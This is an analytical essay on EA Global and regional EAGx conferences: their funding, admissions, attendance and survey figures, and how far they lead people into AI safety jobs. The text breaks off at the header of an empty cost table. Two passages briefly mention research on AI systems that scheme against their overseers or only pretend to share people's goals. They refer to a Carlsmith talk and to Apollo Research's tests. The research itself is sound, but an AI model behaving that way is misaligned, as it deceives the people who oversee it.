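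Funding was one reason for the experiment. Most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team that supported work on these risks and preferred conferences about them to other specialised events. Most of CEA's events staff were also inclined to focus on these risks, though many were interested in running conferences on other causes. CEA had also heard from people in other fields that the Bay Area events were less useful to them because few of their colleagues came. By announcing the focus in advance, CEA could at least let them know what to expect.

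CEA kept the EA Global name because it didn't want to build a new brand for a trial, and because it doubted that many people outside the movement thought of "global catastrophic risks" as a field. It thought a conference on AI safety alone would attract outsiders better, but its events staff were not AI experts and would have needed a partner organisation to shape the content.

The announcement divided readers. One called it "corrosive" to the idea of a movement open to many causes, and thought sister organisations should do this kind of work. Another found the decision natural after the last few Bay Area conferences, but regretted that there might be no general EA Global in the Americas that year. CEA later held one in Boston. An animal advocate wanted CEA to go much further and mostly replace EA Global with small specialist events. In the advocate's experience, an EA Global was three or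 four barely related conferences in one building, and animal advocates and AI researchers rarely got beyond telling each other what they did. The advocate added that newcomers could ask someone in their local group beginner's questions about AI without anyone having to fly.

Robinson has defended mixed events. He wrote that AI safety advocates had sought advice from animal welfare campaigners on regulation and on persuading companies to adopt voluntary standards, and he doubted that the two groups would have worked together without the movement. Another example is his own view of AI safety, which he had dismissed as a delusion of privileged people in technology. A friend tried for years to interest him in it and failed. He changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who shared his values, often vegans who gave 10% of their income to the poor.

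Both may be right. Robinson changed his mind gradually while working at Open Philanthropy, so his story is a better argument for having several causes in one movement than for bringing them together at a weekend conference. But local groups can't easily replace the meetings between AI advocates and experienced animal campaigners, because few cities have both.

EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks) drew 820 people. Recorded talks included Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that scheme against their overseers and Tessa Alexanian on preventing engineered pandemics. CEA did not publish a breakdown of what attendees worked on, but some attendees complained that the programme focused too much on AI and too little on other catastrophic risks. CEA's *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* compares the event with those of the year before.

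| Average per respondent or attendee | Bay Area 2024 | Bay Area 2023 | All EA Globals, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the event, out of 10 | 8.78 | 8.54 | 8.70 |
| New connections | 9.05 | 11.5 | 9.72 |
| Connections that might help the person's work | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.09 |
| Meetings in the conference app | 6.73 | 5.26 | 5.24 |

A narrower focus should make it easier to find useful people, and the figures weakly support this. About 46% of new connections seemed likely to help someone's work, compared with 42% in 2023. But attendees made fewer connections of both kinds than at the previous Bay Area conference, even though they held more meetings.

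The meeting counts also cast doubt on the earlier estimate of 12.5 meetings per person for London 2025. If CEA's total of 10,000 counted each meeting once per participant, the London average would be about 6.3, much closer to the figures in the table. The total may instead have included meetings that people arranged outside the app.

Only 184 people, or 22% of attendees, answered the survey. Of these, 37% found the event more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable, while the other 20% had never been to one. These results favor the conference's focus, but the people most likely to dislike it had been told in advance that the conference wasn't really for them, and those who stayed away weren't surveyed.

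About 90% of respondents thought they would probably have come to an ordinary EA Global instead. A couple of newcomers with at least 15 years' work experience said they had come because of the focus. CEA acknowledged that it might have lost similar people from other fields.

CEA did not repeat the special focus. In a comment under *Announcing EA Global 2025*, Robert Harling explained that CEA wanted to concentrate on the movement's principles, and that a large majority of the 2024 attendees would have come without the focus. The second reason is convincing if the focus was meant to attract new people, but less convincing if it was meant to improve the event for people who would have come anyway, since four times as many respondents preferred the specialised event as preferred the standard one.

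CEA kept some involvement in specialised events. It has supported two summits on existential risk outside the EA Global series, and by 2025 it had a programme lead for AI events.

### How neutral admissions can favour AI

In late 2024, CEA said it had no target for the number of attendees from each cause and didn't systematically favour any cause in admissions. AI safety attendees could still be by far the largest group at a conference, because CEA can only choose among the people who apply.

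Suppose 500 people who work on AI and 500 who work on animals or global health apply to a conference, and CEA approves the same proportion of each group. Half the attendees will work on AI. If 100 of the others don't apply the following year because they met too few colleagues, AI's share will rise to 56% even though the admission rule hasn't changed. CEA had heard from attendees in the Bay Area, where several leading AI companies are based, that they met too few colleagues. A conference elsewhere might start with a different mix, so Bay Area attendance may not be typical of all EA Globals.

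Employers probably have a similar effect. If more AI safety groups than animal charities are hiring, more people who want AI jobs have a reason to come, which gives the employers a reason to return. Applicants in a growing field may also find it easier to show that they can advance in their careers, one of CEA's two main criteria. In 2019, however, CEA was more likely to refuse people from crowded fields such as machine learning, which would have reduced this advantage.

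Robinson wrote that he would probably feel wrong spending money from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team on a conference purely about animal welfare. He also had to show progress on his funders' priorities to get more money. But the team's support also paid for general conferences, so animal advocates benefited from money given mainly because of catastrophic risks.

Robinson also listed the views of staff and experts as influences on CEA's priorities. A commenter pointed out that these are not independent of the funders, because the work that CEA can get money for affects who wants a job there, and the staff then decide which experts to listen to. The commenter wanted CEA to tell newcomers plainly when it emphasised a cause for practical reasons such as funding. The request seems modest, and Robinson's post partly met it.

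Robinson saw a similar feedback loop in surveying experts. CEA could use surveys of people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leading figures in the movement, to justify more emphasis on existential risk. It might then invite more people who worked on existential risk to the next forum, and their answers would justify increasing it further. He still rejected the alternative of matching the whole community's views, because some members have thought much harder than others about which causes matter. He also saw the community as CEA's team rather than its customers.

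### Disagreement among the movement's leaders

CEA surveyed those leading figures before the 2023 forum. Of the 45 people it invited, 41 answered, most of them in early August. On average, they wanted 47% of the movement's resources over the next five years to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. The next largest shares were 14% for people alive today and 12% each for animals and pandemic risks.

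They were much less sure about publicity. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), they gave the statement "we should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas" an average of 4.5, but their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5. They agreed more clearly that most outreach for effective altruism should discuss AI safety (5.6) and that most outreach for AI safety should leave effective altruism out (5.4). They leaned against replacing all three yearly EA Globals with conferences on particular causes (3.1).

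These answers are partly compatible. Someone can think that AI deserves almost half of the movement's effort and still want newcomers to hear about several causes, either because newcomers should make up their own minds or because AI safety would recruit better under its own name. CEA warned that respondents had answered quickly and did not speak for the movement. Several of the people it invited, including Robinson and CEA's events director, Amy Labenz, had or later gained a say in how CEA ran its conferences.

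After taking over CEA, Robinson said in the opening talk at EA Global London 2024, published as *Three journeys for effective altruism*, that it was appropriate for AI safety to have the most representation in the movement and that he didn't expect this to change. He added that the committee that hired him had been open to a chief executive who focused only on AI. A few months later he wrote that he sometimes worried the emphasis on AI could go too far.

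In autumn 2026 he told AFP that AI safety was the cause with the most emphasis "right now", but that it would be false to say that effective altruism was AI safety. He added that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. That funding is fair evidence against the view that the movement cares only about AI, but it is weak evidence about the conferences, because AI safety groups have to find people to fill their vacancies, while donors can pay for bed nets without meeting anyone.

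## EAGx and other regional events, and their place in AI safety

The first two EAGx conferences took place on 30 April 2016 in Boston and Berkeley. Over the next ten years, local teams ran 67 EAGx events and 18 EA Summits in 20 countries, and CEA counts more than 24,500 attendees. The largest was EAGxBoston in 2022, with 935 people. Berlin has hosted five, more than any other city, and Australasia has the longest-running series, with eight conferences since 2016.

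The 2026 calendar began with events in Mexico City, Stockholm and Washington in the spring. EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* lists Berkeley, Singapore, India and Oxford for August and September, then Berlin and Australasia for November. Location greatly affects what someone interested in AI safety can get from attending. Berkeley is close to several leading AI companies, while Mexico City is a long flight from most of the organisations an attendee might want to work for.

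### How a local team puts one together

A local team finds the venue and runs the conference with CEA's money and software, but CEA also has a say in where and when it happens. When CEA advertised for people to join the organising team in *EAGx and Summit events are coming up*, it was already planning a Bay Area EAGx for August or September 2026. A CEA coordinator was also one of the main people who chose to hold the 2025 Indian conference in New Delhi in December, despite the city's winter air pollution. *EAGxIndia 2025* (2025) urged caution, and the coordinator replied that most attendees at earlier Indian conferences came from the Delhi area and that the team's next possible date was March 2026.

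Hutton, who led the team, reports in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* that six organisers spent around 1,580 hours on a conference for 242 people, or about six and a half hours per attendee. Hutton worked a third of those hours. Two years earlier, 23 organisers had spent 2,440 hours, so a small team seems to be more efficient. The team also depended on CEA's website, where applications once closed early by mistake. Because of the time difference, nobody fixed this until late in the evening in New Zealand, and some people may never have applied as a result.

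The local team also decides how much of the programme is about AI. Hutton's team assumed that fewer than half of attendees would be in a session at any time, and saw no need for a talk on every cause at every level. On the first evening, the team replaced the usual public keynote with an organisation fair. Each organisation had 30 to 45 seconds on stage to explain what it did and who should talk to it, and then everyone went into the fair. This is probably more useful than a keynote for a newcomer looking for work, because she learns which tables to visit.

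The Centre for Effective Altruism encourages people to apply to an EAGx if they have finished an introductory course on effective altruism or know the ideas as well. A student who has just become interested in AI safety can therefore apply before doing any work on it. EAGx organisers also tend to favour people who live nearby, whereas EA Global does not. They might advise a British applicant to the Boston event to try the Oxford one instead.

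An EAGx can still be hard to get into. EAGxNigeria received 917 applications for its July 2025 conference and approved 443, or 48% (Elabi, Florens and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective on the first-ever EAGxNigeria, 2025*). EA Global approved 84% the year before. The Nigerian team had planned to accept 200 people, accepted more than twice as many, and still turned away applicants it thought were good because it had run out of room. The two rates come from different groups of applicants, so they don't show which conference had the higher standard, but they suggest that demand in Nigeria was far greater than one conference could meet.

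Hutton's team was more worried about admitting people too early. At least one newcomer at the Australasia event had a bad time because the conversations were too advanced for them, though several others at a similar stage enjoyed it. The team also caught several fraudulent applications from people trying to get travel money in advance.

### Summits as a trial run

Nigeria and Brazil each held a Summit the year before their first EAGx. *Retrospective on EA Nigeria Summit* reports that the Nigerian Summit drew 472 applications for 170 places and cost $24,611, which CEA paid. About 220 people attended the Brazilian Summit in June 2024, and 62% of them were new to effective altruism. EA Brazil put the cost at $45 per person and had five organisations at the career fair. Brazil's first EAGx, *EAGxSãoPaulo 2025*, was designed for 300 people, with AI safety and governance among its five main topics.

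A Summit lets CEA test cheaply whether a local team can run an event and whether people will come, but costs vary. A one-day event in Santiago cost $195 per person (Sargent, 2025, *EA Summit*), more than four times the Brazilian figure. Only 87 of the 133 registrants attended, which raised the cost per person. AI safety was one of six subjects that day, so a newcomer would have heard about it but probably not in much depth.

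### How much the regional events grew in 2025

Li and colleagues report that the number of different people who attended an EAGx rose from 2,866 in 2024 to 3,238 in 2025. The number at Summits rose from 409 to 1,095, entirely because there were nine Summits instead of three. Average attendance per Summit fell from about 136 to 122.

CEA reports a 20% increase for EAGx, but its own figures show an increase of 13%. The notes to the table do not explain the difference. According to one note, CEA counted a student summit in London as an EAGx, but this affects only what the totals include, not how the percentage is calculated from them. The 20% is probably a mistake, because the same table contains other errors. For example, it lists the growth from 36 to 84 committed members in a programme for university groups as 233%, when it was 133%.

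Even 13% probably overstates how much the established conferences grew. In a comment in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, a report on the conference he led, James Herbert pointed out that the total included new events in Nigeria and São Paulo. He suspected that attendance per event was close to flat. Nigeria's 290 attendees equal more than three-quarters of the rise of 372 people. If São Paulo drew even a third of the 300 people it was designed for, the two new conferences account for the whole rise, unless many of their attendees also went to another EAGx.

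This growth is still useful for AI safety, perhaps more useful than bigger crowds in Berlin or Boston would have been, because a country's first conference reaches people who may have had no realistic chance to attend one before. A second conference there mostly gives people another chance to attend.

### Berkeley, Amsterdam and Abuja

*EAGxBerkeley 2026* announced a conference at Lighthaven for around 500 people from the Bay Area, covering a range of causes. An event in Amsterdam the previous December had a similar number of people but far fewer AI companies nearby. EAGxNigeria, in Abuja, was smaller and even further from the main AI employers.

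| | Berkeley, August 2026 | Amsterdam, December 2025 | Abuja, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 expected | 517 attended | 290 attended |
| AI in the programme | One of several causes | A headline talk on when human-level AI might arrive, alongside animals, climate and giving | One of at least five causes |
| Employers and funders | Several leading AI companies based nearby; CEA funds EAGx events | Speakers from 80,000 Hours and several charities; CEA funded the event | 14 exhibitors; CEA funded the event |
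| Results reported | None so far | 57 giving pledges | 18 giving pledges and a survey of attendees' plans |

Berkeley has an advantage as a location for people who want AI safety jobs. Employers can send staff for an afternoon without paying for flights, and a candidate who has a good conversation on Saturday can visit the office the following week. But people in the Bay Area need a regional conference least, because they live near the employers all year and EA Global came to San Francisco that February. The event could still have helped local people who would not have got into EA Global. Its organisers do not seem to have published results yet, so it is too early to say whether it did.

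The Amsterdam conference drew 517 people, up from 380 in Utrecht in 2024, and 53% of the 517 were at their first EAGx. The best-known AI speaker was Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. EA Netherlands billed his talk as "AGI in 2032, Not 2027", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. This was a general conference, though, and *The lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is here* also lists sessions on plant-based food, strategy for animal advocates and how to compare climate charities. Herbert's team also invited people with a reputation outside the movement, such as the head of the health charity Helen Keller Intl.

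Herbert attributed much of the growth to professional marketing. Applications had risen from 570 to 906, and the cost per attendee had fallen from €586 to €387 because more people shared the fixed costs. When a reader asked how he knew that marketing was responsible, he said he couldn't separate its effect from other causes, such as Amsterdam being better known than Utrecht. His best guess was that marketing explained 30–35% of the increase, or roughly 100 to 120 applications.

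Even that looks high given his own numbers. Instagram adverts produced 709 names and email addresses, but only 30 to 40 of those people clicked through to the application page from the follow-up emails. Some of the others may have found the page on their own, and the team also used LinkedIn and posters. In the survey after the event, about 2% of those who answered the question said they had heard of the event through Instagram. Advertising probably did bring in some newcomers, but organisers elsewhere shouldn't count on a similar jump.

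The main result Herbert reports is that attendees made 26 pledges to give away 10% of their income and 31 trial pledges, the most at any EAGx up to then. This has little to do with AI careers. Attendees also reported ten new connections each, the same as in Utrecht, even though the spaces for one-to-one meetings were too noisy for a proper conversation.

The programme in Abuja covered AI alongside global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and nuclear security. The organisers chose speakers whose work was relevant to the region, and most of them were from there. Attendees confirmed 422 one-to-one meetings in the app, or about three per person if each meeting involved two people. That is less than half the average at the 2024 EA Global in the Bay Area. Survey respondents nevertheless made almost 11 new connections each, so they must have met many people in other ways.

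Israel Ayeni, a volunteer at the conference who organises a university group in Nigeria, commented under the report by Elabi and colleagues that the conversations had persuaded him to learn technical AI and aim for a career in AI safety. He asked readers for advice, contacts and grants. This is one person's intention a few months after the event, but it illustrates how people at a regional conference can help someone who already knows the movement choose a direction early on.

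### Flights and visas

Many people can't afford to travel to EA Global. Regional events are much easier to afford for people who live nearby. The Nigerian team approved 325 applicants who lived in Nigeria and so did not need to cross a border. It sent visa letters and guidance to foreign attendees who needed them.

Travel can be expensive even for a regional conference. The Nigerian organisers spent $63,654 on travel support, slightly more than the $61,459 they spent on everything else, including staff. Distances within Nigeria are long, and 26 approved applicants lived in Kenya and 18 in Uganda. For many attendees, the travel grant may have mattered as much as the location.

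Organisers therefore have to choose between bringing people together from a whole continent and holding more events closer to where they live. In 2025, CEA and its Latin American organisers tried the second approach by turning a conference for all of Latin America into one mainly for Mexico. CEA moved some of the travel money to the new event in Brazil. Attendance in Mexico City fell from 253 to 182, according to *EAGxCDMX 2025 retrospective*, and around 50 applicants cancelled for lack of funding. People from some countries also had visa problems.

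People who could no longer get to Mexico City had other options, but these were not always as good. For example, the 2025 edition of EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* lists a Summit in Bogotá that November. Summits are mainly for newcomers, so a Colombian beginner might have got as much from it as from a conference in Mexico, but a Colombian AI safety researcher who needed to meet other researchers would have had less reason to go. The organisers in Mexico believed that several smaller events would produce more connections across the region than one large one. They may well be right about the total number of connections, but people in small fields could still lose out.

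### Finding AI safety work afterwards

In the Abuja survey, 53 people planned to apply for a full-time job and five planned to hire someone for one. Seventy-seven planned to apply for a grant or scholarship, and nine planned to identify someone to fund. These figures cover all causes and only show intentions. An employer can fill several vacancies, and attendees can apply to organisations that weren't there. Still, the large gap suggests that most applicants would have to look for work and funding elsewhere.

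Before the 2025 EAGx India conference, organisers asked people what they wanted to see there, and AI safety and governance was the most popular choice. EAGx India's *Inside EA India* reports that 58.3% chose it, though there were only 60 responses and some people may have answered twice. More than half of those who answered a question about obstacles mentioned a lack of jobs, fellowships and internships relevant to India. Their answers were not specifically about AI safety, but the organisers estimated that the whole Indian EA community had only about 25 active organisations across all causes.

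The conference led to more local activity. By February 2026, community members had organised an online AI safety event, which 70 people attended, and a talk on AI safety in a new careers series. Online events like these let people find collaborators in their own country without waiting for the next EAGx. Experienced people were harder to find. When EAGx India started a mentorship programme in January, 15 people applied and the organisers matched five with a mentor. The other ten may have been a poor fit for the available mentors, but a shortage of senior people seems at least as likely.

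*What 300 conversations taught us about community building*, by the team behind two of the Indian conferences, describes why people give up. The team wrote that India has plenty of technical talent, but that many people miss opportunities because they have no research training. Months can pass without visible progress, while friends in ordinary jobs get promoted. Some also expect to support their parents or younger siblings, so they can't spend long on unpaid projects. A two-day conference can introduce these people to researchers, but it can't train them or provide an income while they learn.

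The same team suggested judging community work against a hypothetical event that helps 10 of 250 attendees change careers on a budget of $100,000. They did not claim that EAGxIndia had achieved this. One reader asked them for examples of material change the Indian community had brought about in the previous five years.

The Netherlands has more to offer, but EA Netherlands also says few junior AI safety jobs were available there. It describes a mathematics graduate who took training programmes in technical AI safety, found an internship through a WhatsApp group and then became a full-time researcher. He said he probably wouldn't have made the change without the community and its shared office in Amsterdam. A computer science graduate heard a talk on European AI policy at a national AI safety retreat, won a fellowship and then got a research job at a policy organisation. A marketing professional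 took an introductory course and, within months, helped revive an AI safety group in Amsterdam.

EA Netherlands does not mention an EAGx in any of these accounts. It chose the cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often the conference helps someone into AI safety. They suggest that regular contact is important, since all three people had an office, a course or a local group to go back to. An EAGx held in the country about every 18 months can introduce people to these groups but can't replace them. EA Netherlands reached a similar view about its work in general and plans to put new resources into meeting people in person throughout the year.

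Someone without a local AI safety employer can look for remote work or move abroad. A Dutch graduate can take a job in Brussels or Berlin without a work permit, but a Nigerian or Indian engineer usually needs a work visa and a sponsoring employer to work in London or San Francisco. A regional conference lets her find out whether AI safety suits her before she tries to move.

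## Jobs, grants and collaborations: how they arise and what has been measured

### From a conversation to a grant, a job or a project

Someone who attended EAGxSingapore in 2022 later received funding for independent research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also won a place on MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. They said that without the conference they would never have received the funding or had the courage to apply to MATS.

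Ollie Base, who led CEA's support for EAGx events, collected this account in an early 2023 survey of people who had attended community events in the second half of 2022. He quoted the answers anonymously. This attendee did not explain how the conference led to the grant. They may have met a funder there, or only someone who told them that such grants existed.

Another attendee reported meeting someone who recommended that they apply for a planning grant for an organisation. The same person later evaluated the application, which succeeded, and the grant let the attendee work on the organisation full time. Base removed the organisation's name, so it is unclear whether it had anything to do with AI safety.

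Base's clearest account of a hire is of an internship. The attendee met a woman who told them about her organisation and invited them to apply, and they got the place. They were already planning to move into a higher-impact career, so the meeting probably affected where they went more than whether they changed careers.

Collaborations are harder to measure. One attendee met AI safety researchers who helped them enter the field, explore research agendas and plan a trip to the United States, and they were still in touch months later. Another started a project with ten people from the conference, and the group had met weekly since. Neither attendee said what the work had produced.

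Amy Labenz, events director at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), recalls in CEA's review of EA Global's first ten years that she collected photos of people at the moment they got hired. In the same review, Labenz and Angelina Li both describe how Li came to work at CEA. Li volunteered at the Boston conference in 2017, and Labenz wrote down her name as someone who had done well. Five years later Labenz asked whether Li would consider joining her team, and Li took the job. The job was not in AI safety, but the delay matters for every survey below, because a survey six months after the conference would have missed this hire.

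### Careers that began at smaller events

Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, collected nine accounts in which people who now work in AI safety explain, under their own names, how a meeting led to a job, though the meetings took place at smaller events. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where her team funds programmes that bring people into the field, including CEA's.

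Adam Kaufman joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat for its members, he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They talked in a hot tub, and Kaufman thinks he probably wouldn't have his current job without that conversation. After the retreat, he applied to MATS, spent the programme working at Redwood, took time off from university to continue, and stayed.

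Max Nadeau's path was faster. At a small workshop in the Bay Area in 2022, Tao Lin offered him a teaching post at Redwood's machine learning course and gave him three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had expected to be in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The post turned into an internship, during which he got to know the grantmaker who later offered him a job at what is now Coefficient Giving.

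Marius Hobbhahn gives the best account of how a new organisation started. He began AI safety research in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then paused his PhD and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share people's goals, and that nobody was building tests for this, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. MATS gave him time to develop the plan and introduced him to his first colleagues, and his mentor encouraged him. AI safety funders provided the starting money. He says Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

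In all three cases, the people involved worked together for weeks or months after first meeting and before making the commitment. An engineer who meets a research manager at EA Global therefore benefits much more if the manager's organisation offers internships, or if a programme like MATS has a place for her.

None of the nine people mentions EA Global or an EAGx, although one first found the movement through an online student summit that CEA ran. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked the accounts, and there are only nine. Even if one in eight people in the field credited the conferences, there would be about a 30% chance that nobody in a random group of nine did.

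### What attendees say they gained

CEA reports that attendees have made over 155,000 meaningful connections at EA Global since 2018, or about 8.6 for each of the more than 18,000 attendees it reports. CEA does not explain how it reached the total, but it probably multiplied the average among survey respondents by the number of attendees, since many attendees don't answer its surveys. If non-respondents made fewer connections, the total is too high. The total also counts a new connection twice when both people report it.

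CEA also says that attendees rate EA Global as five to six times more valuable than the best alternative use of their time, with some estimates as high as fifteen times. Taken literally, this means attendees think two days at the conference are worth ten to twelve days of the useful work they would otherwise have done. The ratings are good evidence that attendees were glad they came, but weak evidence of impact, because respondents had already chosen to attend and had to imagine the alternative. The ratio also covers only attendees' time, not what CEA spent on them.

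Base surveyed about 500 attendees three to eight months after the events. They reported about as many new connections as they had at the time, which suggests that enthusiasm right after the event hadn't inflated their first answers. He also asked how many of these connections might speed up their progress, for instance by leading to a job or becoming a collaborator. At EAGx events, attendees put an average of 3.0 of their 7.1 new connections in this group.

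He then read every written answer and scored it. He gave 50 points for a new project in one of the movement's cause areas; 20 for an internship, job or full-time grant; 10 for a change of focus to one of these areas; 5 for a future collaborator; and 1 for a conversation that made someone take an opportunity more seriously. He reduced the score if the attendee thought the same thing might have happened anyway.

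At each event, the top three stories accounted for 20–55% of all the points. Base acknowledged that his scale made this likely, since its highest score is 50 times its lowest. Still, many answers scored nothing, including one from an attendee who had met "a like-minded EA". This fits what most people would expect of a networking event, where a few attendees get a job and the rest enjoy the weekend and benefit slightly.

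Base wanted to compare EAGx events with the small retreats that CEA also paid for.

| | EAGx events | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Cost per attendee | About $880 | About $1,573 |
| New connections per attendee | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Connections that might speed up their progress | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost per impact point | About $1,219 | About $1,711 |

The last row also allows for the chance that an event would have gone ahead without CEA. People got about as much out of retreats as out of conferences, but retreats cost nearly twice as much. This seems to conflict with the stories of Kaufman and Nadeau, whose careers depended on small gatherings, though most of Base's retreats were for people who organise local or professional groups. A retreat that puts promising students in a house with potential employers could well do better, and Base cautioned that his results might not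 apply to events with other aims.

Base's figures also give some support to Eli Nathan's view that people were less likely to change careers after an online event. Online attendees made about 47% as many connections as people at in-person EAGx events, but earned only about 36% as many impact points. The online conference was still more cost-effective by this measure, because it cost less than a tenth as much per person.

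### What job records add

CEA also counts people who hold jobs it considers high-impact. According to Li and colleagues, the number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025. Each year's count includes people who held such a job that year and had engaged with a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years. CEA identifies the jobs from public LinkedIn data. Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on people replying or remembering, and a job is a more concrete outcome than a connection.

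The count is weak evidence about conferences. Clicking a single link in the movement's newsletter is enough to count as engagement, so the 2,700 may include people who have never been to an event. The total covers every cause area, and CEA has not published how many of the jobs are in AI safety. About 30% of the growth came from people who already had high-impact jobs when they first engaged with CEA, so someone in such a job who first engages by attending an EA Global to recruit staff raises the count even if she hires nobody.

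The other 70%, or about 315 people, reflects new jobs among people who had engaged with CEA before. Li and colleagues say that the measure is "not a causal analysis" and that other programmes also help people change careers. They think it mostly reflects CEA's work in 2023 and 2024, because people take time to find jobs. If so, the growth in conference attendance in 2025 should affect the figures for 2026 and 2027. A rise in those years could also have other causes, such as several AI safety groups expanding in the same year and hiring people who would have found them without a conference.

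### What people in the field give credit to

In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked people who were already working on catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, how they got there. Eli Rose, who reported on the survey, wrote that it had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's general survey of the movement but asked each for much more information, including their life story. The team chose people who were likely to have been influenced recently. This is the survey in which about half of CEA's impact on respondents came through its conferences.

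The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. One open-ended question was about the four most important influences on their career path. Answers included a partner and the respondent's own curiosity. Bergal sorted the answers into groups, some of which appear below.

| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share of 329 |
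|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

This is better evidence than an attendee survey in one respect, because the survey was not about conferences and the 38 respondents who named one had thought of it themselves. A conference that merely helped would also not make someone's top four. It is impressive that conferences lasting only a few weekends came up as often as Yudkowsky's writing, which has drawn people into AI safety for two decades.

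The survey can't show how often a conference changes a career, because it left out everyone who attended and then did something else. If 38 people credit the conferences, they could be 38 of 100 attendees or 38 of 10,000. A respondent might also have attended only because a university group paid for the trip, and then had to decide whether to list the group or the conference.

Bergal names other weaknesses. Her team found some respondents through the very organisations it was assessing, and people may have thought of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds because it was running the survey. Coefficient Giving also had an interest in the results, since it was partly checking on grants it had made. The answers mainly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. Bergal believes that people now more often discover AI safety without going through effective altruism first, so the conferences could have a smaller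 share of influence today. MATS, by contrast, was new when many respondents chose their careers and would probably score higher now.

Bergal uses the survey to defend what she calls the multiplier effect. A person who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life almost doubles the impact of her own career. This depends on whether such efforts change what people do. The survey gives Bergal some support, since 60% of respondents listed at least one programme that her team was funding. But people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise, and a study with a comparison group doesn't have to rely on their judgement.

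### A study with a comparison group

James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, who served on the committee for EAGxAustralia 2023, surveyed attendees in the weeks before the conference in Melbourne that September and again about six months later. For comparison, they put the same questions to people who did not attend, whom they found mainly through a mailing list and Facebook groups. In total, 78 people completed both surveys.

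Fodor and Tidmarsh asked respondents about their behaviour, such as how many events they had attended and when they last applied for a job or grant in the movement, and about their attitudes, such as how much priority AI risk deserved. They did not ask for opinions of the conference. They then subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a bad year for the economy.

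Across 20 measures, the only significant difference was in donations. Attendees gave slightly more than before, while non-attendees gave A$1,263 less. Fodor and Tidmarsh doubt that the conference caused the difference. Australia's tax year ends in June, so people who donate once a year would have reported a large gift in the first survey and none in the second. Most of the difference disappears without the three largest donors. Neither views about AI risk nor job applications changed significantly.

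The most surprising result is that attendees' number of connections did not rise significantly compared with the other group. Fodor and Tidmarsh asked how many people in the movement a respondent knew well enough to ask a favour, which is close to CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees started with an average of 12.9, and people at in-person EAGx events had reported about 7.8 new connections each in Base's survey, so a rise to around 20 might have been expected.

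New connections may replace older ones that have faded, or people may be bad at estimating such numbers. One respondent in the comparison group put the figure at 200 in the first survey and 100 in the second. Whatever the reason, this result is a good argument against counting all of CEA's 155,000 connections as lasting additions to people's networks.

The study is much weaker evidence about careers. If one in ten attendees had found a job or grant through the conference, the group of about 38 attendees would have included only three or four such people. A success could also have looked like a failure on the question about job applications, because it asked how recently respondents had applied, and someone who found a job soon after the conference would have stopped applying.

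The study could also have missed small effects. A commenter cited a calculation by a colleague, Willem Sleegers, that a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting a 0.2-point rise, due to attending, in the average answer to the questions about attitudes and habits. A rise of that size is roughly what happens when a fifth of people move up one step on the scale. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 200 people in each group.

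The two groups were also quite different to begin with. Attendees had more friends in the movement and donated less, probably because more of them were students. Difference-in-differences assumes that the groups would have changed in the same way without the conference, even if they started at different levels. That may not be true here, since students are more likely than established professionals to be about to choose a career.

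Another commenter, a molecular biologist who had attended, suggested that many attendees were already as involved as they could be, since someone who volunteers every week and reads everything the movement publishes can't score much higher. A third commenter had moved from donating half of his income to leading a biosecurity team, which he attributed partly to discussions with other members. He thought his impact had risen a great deal, although he had been fully committed before the change.

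Base welcomed the study on behalf of CEA's events team and found the result for connections interesting. But he said CEA mainly wanted to help people find jobs, opportunities and collaborators, and expected much of the value to come from a few cases that a study like this would miss. His reply is fair and fits his earlier survey. The claim is hard to test, though, because CEA would have to follow many people to find those few cases.

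Fodor and Tidmarsh proposed an experiment in which organisers would take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. Random admission would make the two groups comparable, but 60 people are too few to measure effects on careers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in job changes from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 140 people in each group. CEA could reach that number by combining several conferences, though the result would apply only to borderline applicants.

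CEA may already have the data for a cheaper study. It could use LinkedIn, as it does for its annual count, to compare the jobs 2024 attendees hold two or three years later with those of the 216 people who cancelled because they could not afford to come. The two groups would differ in income and often in nationality, which affects who can take a job in London or San Francisco. But those who cancelled had passed the same admissions process and wanted to go, so they are a much closer match for attendees than people on a mailing list.

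### What one more hire might cost

EA Global London 2025 had 1,596 attendees and cost CEA about $850 for each of them after their own contributions, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. The net cost was therefore about $1.36 million. To calculate the cost per additional hire, we would also need to know how many people found a job through the conference and what share of those hires would not otherwise have happened, but both numbers are missing.

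CEA has not published either number for London, so the hires and percentages in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed hires | If 10% would not have happened otherwise | If 25% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
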